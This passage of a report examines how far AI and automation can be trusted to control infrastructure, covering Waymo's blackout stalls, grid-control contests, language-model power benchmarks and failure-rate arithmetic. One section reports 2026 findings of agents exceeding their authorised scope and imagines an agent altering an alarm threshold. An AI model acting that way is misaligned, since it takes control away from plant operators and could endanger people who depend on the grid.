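- Older human-driven cars lack recent safety features. A study of insurance claims that Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed this by using drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury.

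The evidence is also almost entirely about one company, Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a former rival, and 10 for Zoox, but neither company disclosed its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead. That method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do. A city considering an application from another company can't rely on Waymo's record.

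### Remote assistance

When the software in a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it can contact a remote assistance worker, who looks at the scene and supplies information. The worker doesn't take over the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The worker only has to respond when the car sends a request, whereas a safety driver must watch the road for hours and may stop paying attention.

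A Waymo car acts alone in most situations, but it acts on approval when it waits for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says an outside audit found its programme in line with industry best practice and its cars truly autonomous. But the crash statistics cover the cars together with their remote staff, so they don't measure how safe the software would be if no one answered the cars' requests for help.

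The arrangement is cheap because requests are normally rare and spread out over time. The number of workers it takes to keep up is

requests per hour × hours per request

Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes a worker one minute to answer. About 13 workers could handle them. If something causes every car to send six requests an hour, answering them would take 80 workers. With 20 workers on duty, 3,600 of the 4,800 requests would still be waiting after an hour, and each waiting car might be stopped in an intersection.

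### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and parts of the mobile network failed. Waymo reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers. But in some cases a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go. With so many signals out at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped in the road while they waited. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

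Waymo said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). That is more than eight for each car in the area, so the software could evidently handle a dark signal, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many signals the cars failed to handle. At a conference with the commission in January 2026, the company said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but it didn't say how many had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Local News Matters put the number of inoperable cars at over 1,500, which can't be right for the outage area if the filing is correct.

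Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, which would have caused traffic jams even without driverless cars. City officials were more critical. At a hearing in March, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood described fire trucks and city buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos" (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the surge in requests from the cars also delayed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo.

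Waymo didn't suspend the service straight away, but it eventually told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It told the hearing that its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported, but it called its delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable". Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management and not of the software in the cars. That distinction matters to the engineers who have to fix the problem, but it makes no difference to a fire crew, and a city that licenses a fleet is licensing the company's management of it as well as the software.

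The stoppage doesn't contradict the crash statistics. Stationary cars rarely injure anyone, so the fleet could have had an excellent crash rate that evening. Streetsblog USA points out that the IIHS study counts collisions but not blocked emergency vehicles. An average over millions of miles also can't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. If 800 cars each stall for an hour on the same evening, they can close a city's streets, but hardly anyone notices if those stalls are spread over a year.

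Stopping is usually a good fallback for a single car, because the passengers are safe and other drivers can go round it. But hundreds of cars stopping at once can block roads that ambulances need, particularly in an earthquake or a fire. The remote staff who back up the software may also be unreachable in such an emergency, because cars need a working mobile network to contact them.

Waymo announced a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. It also said it would improve its emergency protocols and training for first responders. The update should reduce confirmation requests and shorten the queue, partly by giving the software more authority, as Google did with its cooling systems. In San Francisco, human confirmation failed when the most cars needed it, which is a good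 reason to depend on it less. But the check presumably existed because the software sometimes got dark intersections wrong, and Waymo hasn't published how often staff refused confirmation.

### Driverless metros

Trains ran without drivers long before taxis did. Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris followed with its Line 14 in 1998. The industry calls this the fourth grade of automation, in which the train starts, stops, opens its doors and handles many faults without staff on board. People in a control centre supervise the whole line.

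None of this requires machine learning. The central safety problem is to keep each train far enough behind the next one, and a short equation solves it:

distance = *v*·*t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*) + margin

Here *v* is the train's speed, *t* the time before the brakes act, and *a* the weakest deceleration the brakes can be relied on to deliver. A train travelling at 20 metres per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs 240 metres plus the margin. If the gap falls below that, the equipment brakes the train. Engineers can test this logic against every combination of inputs that matters, because there are few inputs.

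The builders made the problem this simple by closing off the track. Tunnels, fences and often glass doors along the platform edge keep people away, so the train doesn't have to work out whether a shape ahead is a child or a plastic bag. Waymo needs learned models because it can't close off the streets of San Francisco. A metro's safety record is therefore good evidence that machines can run essential services without staff on board, but almost no evidence about AI. When software isn't good enough for an environment, it may be cheaper to simplify the environment than to improve the software, though people sometimes overlook this option.

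### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers usually keep aircraft on long routes at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Conventional software has long helped them by projecting each aircraft's track forward and alerting them if two tracks come too close. If two airliners are 80 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at 480 knots each, the controller has less than five minutes to notice, decide and speak to a pilot.

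In air traffic control, machine learning mostly improves the predictions that people use. A model trained on past flights can predict how long an aircraft will take to taxi, when it will land, or how a storm will reduce an airport's capacity. Controllers and traffic managers can then delay departures on the ground instead of holding aircraft in the air. A wrong prediction wastes fuel and time, but the controller is still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

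The automated system with the most authority over air traffic is the collision-avoidance device on airliners, which uses conventional software rather than AI. When another aircraft is seconds away, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, and it coordinates with the other aircraft's device so that one climbs and the other descends. Pilots must follow it even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Like a relay on the power grid, it has this authority because its job is narrow enough to test thoroughly.

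Aviation regulators in the US and Europe have taken a gradual approach to AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration favoured introducing AI first where the risk is low. It also distinguished models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in use, which are harder to approve because they change after passing the test. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and advanced automation. Its 2024 guidance covered only the first two.

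### Telephone and data networks

Data networks have also rerouted traffic automatically for decades. When a cable breaks, routers send one another notice of the failure, and each uses a published method to calculate the shortest remaining path. Traffic switches to the new path, often within seconds, without an engineer's approval.

Network companies describe how far they have automated their networks with a scale from the TM Forum, an industry association. A network's rating depends on whether people or software collect information, analyse it, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

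| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0: manual | Monitors the network; people do the rest |
| 1: assisted | Carries out repetitive steps that people have set up |
| 2: partial | Runs closed loops for some equipment under predefined conditions |
| 3: conditional | Adapts to changing conditions within one part of the network |
| 4: high | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
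| 5: full | Runs every service across the whole network |

Large operators have typically described themselves as around level 2 or 3, with level 4 in particular tasks. Several, including China Mobile, set level 4 as their goal for 2025. These claims often rest on the companies' own assessments. One company can also be at level 4 for saving energy and level 2 for repairing faults, so a single level for a whole network is a poor guide to what the software is allowed to do. The scale measures automation of any kind, so a company could reach the middle levels largely with written rules rather than AI.

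A learned controller is well suited to saving energy at mobile phone masts. Masts often transmit on several frequency bands, and overnight one band may be enough. A model can predict when demand will be low and switch the others off. Operators can measure the energy saved and the calls dropped, and can turn every band back on within minutes. Engineers can also set one band to stay on always, so that emergency calls get through whatever the model predicts.

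Changes to the instructions that routers share are much riskier. A bad change can spread as fast as a good one, and it may cut off the connection engineers need to reverse it, so companies often keep a separate network for managing their equipment.

### Trading and payments

Most decisions in a modern stock market happen too fast for people to make, but that doesn't mean AI makes them. A pension fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares over five hours can use a program that sells 333 a minute, so that one huge order doesn't push down the price. The program follows a fixed schedule and doesn't learn. The market crash of May 2010 and the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 both involved conventional trading software.

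Trading firms usually use learned models for prediction, as grid battery operators do. A model might estimate from recent orders whether a price will rise in the next few seconds. A conventional program then decides how much to buy, within limits on order size, total position and possible loss. A firm can also train one model to both predict the price and decide how much to buy, which again leaves no separate forecast to check.

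Exchanges also set limits. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent it stops until the next day. Because a market can close for fifteen minutes without much harm and a power grid can't, learned controllers are safer to try in finance, provided that somebody stops them in time.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, is more concerned about many firms depending on the same suppliers or data than about one model going wrong. In 2024 it listed reliance on a few AI suppliers and more closely correlated trading among the main risks. If several banks' models learn from the same data to sell on a certain signal, they may all sell at once.

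Learned models have much more direct power over ordinary people in payments. When someone uses a bank card, a model estimates the probability *p* that the payment is fraudulent, and software approves or declines it before a person could look at it. If a fraud costs the bank *L* and wrongly refusing an honest customer costs it *C*, the bank should decline when

*p*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*C*

If a missed fraud loses the bank $200 and refusing an honest payment costs it $5, the threshold is about 2.4 per cent. The bank would then refuse payments that are 97 per cent likely to be honest, and by its own accounts it would be right to do so. The customer may well put the cost of a wrong refusal higher than $5.

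A person whose card is declined can easily use cash or another card. As with Waymo's cars, the problem is more serious when many failures happen at once. If a faulty update made the model flag every customer's payments as suspicious, millions of people could be unable to buy food or fuel on the same afternoon, and their calls would overload the bank's phone lines, as happened with Waymo's remote staff. A simple monitor could catch this, for example by restoring the previous model if the share of declined payments suddenly doubles.

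### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of governments refusing to hand a decision to AI, whatever the technology can do. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The first declaration is broader because it also covers the information that leaders receive. This matters because a president with ten minutes to respond to a software-generated warning may have little real choice, even though nothing launches without an order. Both declarations are political statements with no provision for inspections, so other countries have to take them on trust.

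## How well current AI performs control tasks

Learned controllers can keep a small simulated power grid running almost without failure, but they do much worse on larger grids. Language models now solve many short problems in power engineering, though few published tests require them to operate anything. Simulated tests can be more demanding than the real deployments in cooling systems and chemical plants, because researchers can make conditions as bad as they like without risking a real blackout.

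### How a controller learns in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the controller's way of choosing actions a policy, and it is usually a neural network. At each step the policy receives the state of the simulated grid, such as the load on every line, and picks an action, for which the simulator returns a reward. Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

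r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The designers choose γ, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts five minutes, a reward about eight hours away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one. A reward two days away counts for 0.3 per cent, so a controller trained with that setting would give almost no weight to avoiding a blackout two days ahead.

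*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that researchers had to build grid simulators before they could train a policy, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random.

### The grid-operation contests

The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French transmission operator RTE and its partners ran between 2019 and 2023. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest. Each program had to run a grid in RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, for a simulated week in five-minute steps. A line that stayed overloaded too long disconnected and pushed its power onto other lines. The run ended as soon as any customer lost supply.

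The programs could pay power stations to change their output, or they could reroute power almost for free by changing which equipment connects to which busbar (a shared conductor) inside a substation. Rerouting is hard because there are so many options. In a substation with two busbars, *L* lines, *G* generators and *D* groups of customers, the number of possible changes is

2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1

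according to Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*. That gives 55 for a substation with four lines, two generators and one group of customers. A single large substation can have more than 65,000.

A program scored 0 if it did no better than leaving the grid alone and 80 if it completed every week. It could earn up to 20 more points by cutting costs. RTE's own rule-based program scored about 25. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks of the contest with learned controllers. It scored 59.26 in the track where a simulated opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines, and 51.06 in the track that varied the share of renewable energy.

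In the track with the opponent, the leading programs all failed the same 9 of the 24 test weeks, mostly winter weeks with high demand. In the renewables track, they all failed the same 7 of 24, each with a high share of renewables. In some of those weeks the share was 32 per cent, slightly above the 10 to 30 per cent in the training data. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

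The contest is weaker evidence for machine learning than Baidu's victories suggest. The runner-up in the renewables track scored 49.32 without a learned model. Its program tried a list of 200 actions in the simulator and chose among them by written rules. The learned controllers in the top ten also tested their actions in the simulator before taking them, and followed written rules such as doing nothing unless a line was near its limit. Marot and colleagues call the winning performance "super-human", but the published scores compare the programs only with one another. Marot and colleagues expect such programs to assist human operators rather than replace them.

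Learning also added little on the grid from the 2022 contest. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports a score of 37.9 for a simple search that picks the action that looks best for the next step. Four earlier learned controllers scored between 37.1 and 41.8. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was typically three or four points.

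### Small grids and larger ones

The 14-substation grid from the first contest is now close to a solved problem. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested controllers on simulated periods of 28 days. Without intervention, the grid lasted 10.5 per cent of the period on average, or about three days. One basic learned controller did worse than no intervention, keeping the grid running for only seven hours.

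The researchers' best controller lasted for 98.43 per cent of the period. Its design borrows from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. When a line nears its limit, the controller simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one. It trained for about 40 million steps, equivalent to 380 years of operation with a decision every five minutes.

The simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid survived, worked best. The same kind of controller lasted for only 56 per cent of the period when its reward combined several goals. Grid operators have other goals besides survival, such as low cost and little wear on switches, so a controller trained only to keep the grid running would need other software or people to handle them.

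If a blackout were equally likely at every step, a survival figure of 98.43 per cent would correspond to a blackout in about 3 per cent of the 28-day periods, or one every two and a half years. It is not the percentage of decisions that were right. The figure also averages each training run's best result, which makes the controller look better. But the test is harsh, because few real grids would collapse within three days if nobody rerouted power.

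Performance falls sharply on larger grids. Marchesini and colleagues built their benchmark with RTE and the operators of the British and eastern German grids, and tested three standard learning algorithms on it. The table shows the best average survival over a simulated month when the algorithms could reroute power.

| Simulated grid | Best average survival |
|---|---|
| 14 substations | 99% |
| 36 substations, with random line failures | 29% |
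| 118 substations, with planned maintenance only | 19% |
| 118 substations, with random line failures and batteries | 28% |

These results don't show the limit of what learned controllers can do, because Marchesini and colleagues used general-purpose algorithms and stopped training after 48 hours. Contest winners spent months adapting their programs to the task. But an operator couldn't just buy and switch on a program that needs months of expert work for each grid. RTE's real network is also much bigger than any grid in the table.

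Marchesini and colleagues also tried to train a controller to stay within safety limits by penalising it whenever it overloaded a line or cut off customers. On the smallest grid, this controller lasted less time than an ordinary one and still broke the limits often. Because a penalty during training only discourages an action, the case for letting AI act within hard limits depends on having something outside the controller to block unsafe actions, as Google's on-site checks do.

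### Emergency control

In the contests, a program has five minutes between decisions, but some emergencies require action within seconds. After a short circuit, for example, the motors in thousands of air conditioners can stall and lower the voltage. Conventional relays then disconnect fixed blocks of customers. A learned controller could choose how many customers to disconnect and where, and might restore the voltage with fewer people losing power.

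In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Huang and colleagues trained controllers for this task and for braking generators that speed up after a fault, and tested them on two standard simulated grids, one with four generators and one with 39 nodes. The controllers still worked when the researchers added noise to the measurements and errors to the model of the grid. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has pursued the same idea in a project called HADREC. The 2019 results are promising, but they come from simulated faults on small grids, and a real grid can have thousands of nodes.

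Emergencies are also where AI is hardest to compare with human operators. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, note that an operator may never have to perform some of the most important tasks in a whole career. Researchers therefore have little idea how often a person would get them right.

### Fusion experiments

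Fusion research provides a strong example of fast control by a trained neural network. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a gas so hot that it would damage any wall it touched. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that one neural network, trained entirely in a simulator, had controlled all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting them 10,000 times a second. It held the gas in several shapes and once kept two separate rings of gas in the machine at once.

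In 2023 DeepMind's researchers reported that they could control the gas's shape more accurately and train the controller faster. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used a learned controller on a tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability and steer away from it before it developed. DeepMind has since begun working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a larger machine.

These experiments show that a learned controller can be fast enough for demanding physical control, and that skills learned in a simulator can carry over to real equipment. They don't show that it can run for years without a serious mistake. Each experiment lasts seconds, specialists prepare for it, and the machine has its own protection. If the controller fails, the researchers lose an experiment and perhaps some repair time, but nobody loses electricity.

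### From the simulator to the plant

A simulator is always partly wrong, and training can make its errors more dangerous. Suppose a simulator sets a power line's safe limit at 100 MW, but the real limit on a hot day is 95 MW. A cautious human operator might never load the line above 90 MW and would never discover the mistake. A controller trained in the simulator and rewarded for using the line fully would learn to load it to 99 MW and overload the real line every hot afternoon.

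The DeepMind team reduced this problem by varying uncertain physical quantities during training and by steering the controller away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. Grid researchers can do the same, for instance by varying line limits between 90 and 100 MW during training so that the controller learns to leave a margin. This helps only with errors that the researchers anticipated, and the contest weeks with 32 per cent renewables suggest that conditions even slightly outside the training range can cause trouble.

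Marchesini and colleagues list other ways in which Grid2Op differs from real grids. Its data on demand and generation are realistic but synthetic. It lets a program connect any equipment in a substation to either busbar, which real substations often don't allow. It disconnects overloaded lines after a few steps, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. Real operators also have to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single component, but the simulator only disconnects some lines at random, so a program can do well because of which lines happened to be disconnected.

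The contests also gave the programs an unusual advantage by letting them test an action on the simulated grid before taking it. These tests predicted the action's immediate effect using essentially the same physics that determined the actual result. On a real grid, a program would have to rely on an imperfect model and on sensors that are sometimes wrong. Control rooms already have software that estimates the state of the grid and simulates failures, so a program could still test actions in advance, but less reliably than in the contests.

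### Language models on engineering questions

Learned controllers are trained for one task, but language models have broad knowledge that includes much of what engineers have written about power grids. In December 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American utilities, published a test of how well language models could use that knowledge. Specialists wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, according to the American Public Power Association, and each model was tested on each part three times.

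In EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), leading models answered 83 to 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When EPRI asked the same questions without listing possible answers, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on average. Guessing can explain only a little of this. If each question had four options, a model that knew 84 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88 per cent, a gain of four points. Most of the fall probably happened because producing a right answer is harder than recognising one. The open-ended questions are closer to control-room work, because operators do not get a list of options that is certain to include the right one.

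GPT-5 did best on the open-ended questions, scoring 67 per cent with extra weight for difficult questions, according to slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63 and Grok 4 52. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that GPT-5 got 63 per cent of the hardest questions right and the others between 46 and 59 per cent. EPRI's summary gives a range of 46 to 71 per cent for expert-level questions, so the published figures don't fully agree. By either account, the best model got at least a quarter of the hardest questions wrong. Letting models search the web added only 2 to 4 points and sometimes led them to misleading pages.

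All these models have since had successors, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what a model can do in late 2026. EPRI now runs the test as a live benchmark, *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, which it updates as it evaluates new models. The hub's summary still describes lower accuracy on expert-level questions. EPRI Journal recommends that utilities start with uses where mistakes are easy to notice and do little harm, and this advice may stay useful for longer than the scores.

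Answering questions is different from controlling equipment. A model could know every rule about transformers and still misread a live alarm. It could also do badly on an exam about regulations that are irrelevant to maintaining the power supply.

### Agents on engineering tasks

Newer tests give a language-model agent a problem and use software to check whether its solution would work. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) set 41 kinds of task, such as scheduling a battery, setting a protective relay and restoring supply after a fault. A program recalculated the physics of each answer and checked the results against limits. The agent's explanation did not affect its score.

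An agent using GPT-5.5 gave workable answers to 40 of the 41 public tasks in June 2026, and to all 41 in a newly generated set that it could not have seen in training. An agent from the software company Cursor did equally well. All three main agents disagreed with the benchmark's checking program about where a fault was, and inspection showed that the agents were right and the benchmark was wrong.

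Cheaper models did much worse, which matters because utilities often have to run models on their own computers for security. Four of them averaged between 0.66 and 0.93 out of 1 with one set of agent software, and between 0.44 and 0.85 with another. One model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.78 with the first and 0.44 with the second, so a model's test score is weak evidence of how well a product that connects it to different software will perform. The mistakes included battery schedules that exceeded the battery's limits and a fault current a thousand times too small. An engineer who used that current to choose a circuit breaker could install one that fails to stop a real fault.

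The strong scores make the claim that language models can't do power engineering out of date, but they don't show that an agent could run a grid. Trashchenkov used networks with only a few nodes, and each task required one answer, with no later events to handle. The agents also didn't have to use professional simulation software. An agent that fails one such task in twenty would still get all 41 right about 12 per cent of the time, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out that failure rate.

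Other research on language models and grids also does not hand control to the model. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that checks whether a new power station can connect to the grid, and calls agents for grid operations an early-stage technology. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests agents on engineering studies, and *PowerBench* (2026) tests how well they find and reason about information. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) uses grids from the RTE contests, but it pairs the language model with reinforcement learning. A useful next test would have an agent run one of those grids for a simulated month, with false alarms and broken sensors, and compare it with both a learned controller and a rule-based program.

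### What general progress shows

AI has improved so quickly that a poor result from last year is weak evidence about this year's models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The length at which models succeed half the time grew from minutes in 2023 to many hours in 2026.

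This is good evidence that agents are getting better at long pieces of work, including the programming and data analysis that utilities do, but it is weaker evidence about control. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and an agent can often run its code, see an error and try again. An operator who causes a blackout by opening the wrong breaker can't undo it by closing the breaker. A success rate of 50 per cent is also far too low for critical equipment. METR also publishes task lengths for 80 per cent success, but these are several times shorter, and one task in five still fails.

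Greater ability can also make an agent's mistakes more serious. In 2026 AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported agents that went beyond what they were authorised to do, and OpenAI withheld a model from release partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A learned controller with 12 settings can go wrong only by choosing bad values for them, but an agent with access to a plant's network might solve its assigned problem by changing something nobody meant it to touch, such as an alarm threshold. To catch this, tests would need to record everything the agent did as well as check its final answer.

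### What 99 per cent accuracy would mean

Some grid decisions repeat every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A controller that gets a proportion *p* of them wrong makes an average of 288 × *p* errors a day.

| Decisions that are correct | Average time between errors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8 hours (about three errors a day) |
| 99.9% | 3.5 days |
| 99.99% | 35 days |
| 99.999% | 347 days |

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so it would need an error rate of about 1 in 105,000 to make only one error a year. An agent that scored 99 per cent on an exam got 1 answer in 100 wrong, so its error rate would seem to be about a thousand times too high.

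A benchmark score doesn't measure how often a system would make a wrong decision in operation, because test designers leave out most of the easy questions, which don't separate good models from bad ones. In operation, the right decision on a quiet night may be to do nothing for hours. The score depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that some test scenarios in the first RTE contest had no overload, and others had an overload that would disappear without help. A program that never did anything would have passed all of those scenarios and failed most of the others.

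Many errors are harmless. A controller might ask a power station for 101 MW when 100 MW would have been slightly cheaper, and correct itself five minutes later. Governors on the generators make up small differences in the meantime, and limits can block the worst commands. If only one error in a thousand did real damage, a controller that acted every five minutes and was right 99 per cent of the time would cause damage about once a year.

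The average can also mislead in the other direction, because errors tend to cluster. A controller that is wrong 1 per cent of the time makes about 1,050 errors a year. One such controller might make about three minor mistakes a day. Another might get nearly every decision wrong during a four-day ice storm and be right the rest of the year. Both are 99 per cent accurate, but the second fails when the grid has the least room for error.

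A utility could measure the real rate by running a controller in shadow mode. Three years would produce about 315,000 decisions to check, which is enough to measure the rate on ordinary days. But if only one ice storm occurred in that time, the utility would have only one test of how the controller behaves in such a storm.

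## Whether rare failures can be ruled out in advance

Running a controller in shadow mode can show that it makes good decisions on ordinary days. For equipment that can kill people, safety engineers also want evidence that a dangerous failure will happen less than once in, say, ten million hours. No practical amount of testing on one machine can confirm such a low rate, and much of the other evidence engineers use for conventional systems is missing when a controller has learned its behaviour from data.

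### How engineers set failure rates

Functional safety is the discipline of keeping the rate of dangerous equipment failure below a stated target. Its main international standard is IEC 61508. Engineers first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out how reliable the protection must be. In an example from the standard's publisher (IEC, 2022), a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would reduce this to about one death every 800 years.

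The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Functions that work continuously have a maximum rate of dangerous failure per hour, listed in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. Functions that act only in an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, have a maximum probability of failing when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation | Probability of failure on demand |
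|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says the lowest rate anyone can claim for a continuously operating system is one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

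Aviation uses the same figure as its target for catastrophic failures. European rules for large aircraft require such failures to be "extremely improbable", which means no more than one per billion flight hours on average, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024). The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that regulators wanted aircraft systems to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, and that a typical large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. The limit for each is therefore one in a billion hours.

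The target is less strict for a fleet than it seems for one aircraft, because a fleet flies many more hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

### How they justify the rates

For hardware, engineers can usually calculate a failure rate from records of similar parts. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through the example of a system that closes two valves when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Three sensors measure the pressure, two of them have to agree before the system acts, and either valve can stop the flow.

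Past records suggest that a valve of this kind develops a hidden fault about 2.1 times per million hours. If technicians test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance of finding the valve broken at a random moment is about

failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.0000021 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.9 per cent

The calculation assumes that 10 per cent of faults have a cause that affects both valves, such as a mistake in maintenance. On that assumption, both valves would be broken at once about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.01 per cent if their faults were unrelated. The whole system, including sensors and electronics, fails about once in 777 demands. After allowing for more shared faults among the sensors and for annual tests that miss some faults, the Association gets one in 295, which is still SIL 2. Anyone who disputes this result can identify the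 number they think is wrong.

Software doesn't wear out, so this calculation can't cover it. A program that handles a certain input wrongly will do so every time, and the fault goes unnoticed until that input arrives. IEC calls such failures systematic, a category that also includes failures caused by mistakes in specifying what the equipment should do. It cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, in which 44 per cent were caused mainly by errors in the specification and 15 per cent by errors in design and implementation.

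IEC 61508 recommends methods for developing software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and review and test that code. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls the standard's treatment of software odd, because a safety function has a required failure rate but nobody has to demonstrate that the software meets its part of that requirement.

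A learned controller doesn't fit this method well. If a requirement is "never open both valves at once", a reviewer of ordinary software can find the lines of code that enforce it, but none of the fitted numbers in a neural network corresponds to it. The specification is also incomplete, since developers often use machine learning because they can't write down the right response to every situation. Because the development process provides less evidence, engineers have to rely more on testing.

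### What testing can show

Suppose a controller has a constant rate of dangerous failure, λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without one is

e^(−λT)

If it does run for *T* hours without failing, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate at which such a good result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is where e^(−λT) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

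λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

So to show that the rate is below one in ten million hours, *T* must be 30 million hours, which is about 3,400 years of operation for one unit.

| Rate to be shown | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 |
| Below 1 in 1 million (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 |
| Below 1 in 10 million (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 |
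| Below 1 in 100 million (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 billion (aviation) | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Ladkin and Littlewood give a factor of about 4.6 instead of 3 for 99 per cent confidence. A single failure during the test also raises the required test time from 30 million hours to about 47 million, even if engineers don't change the software.

Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in a way that is easier to apply to a trial. If an observer starts with no information about a system and then sees it run for *T* hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

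T ÷ (T + t)

After one year without failure, the chance of a second is therefore 50 per cent, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. An observer who already had good grounds for trusting the system can reasonably be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those grounds and very little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to expect a million hours without failure after testing for 1,000 must more or less believe in the million hours before the test starts.

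Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Engineers find and remove frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. In data on large programs that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, extrapolates the trend from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. It estimates that finding the last bug that mattered in one program would take 340,000 years.

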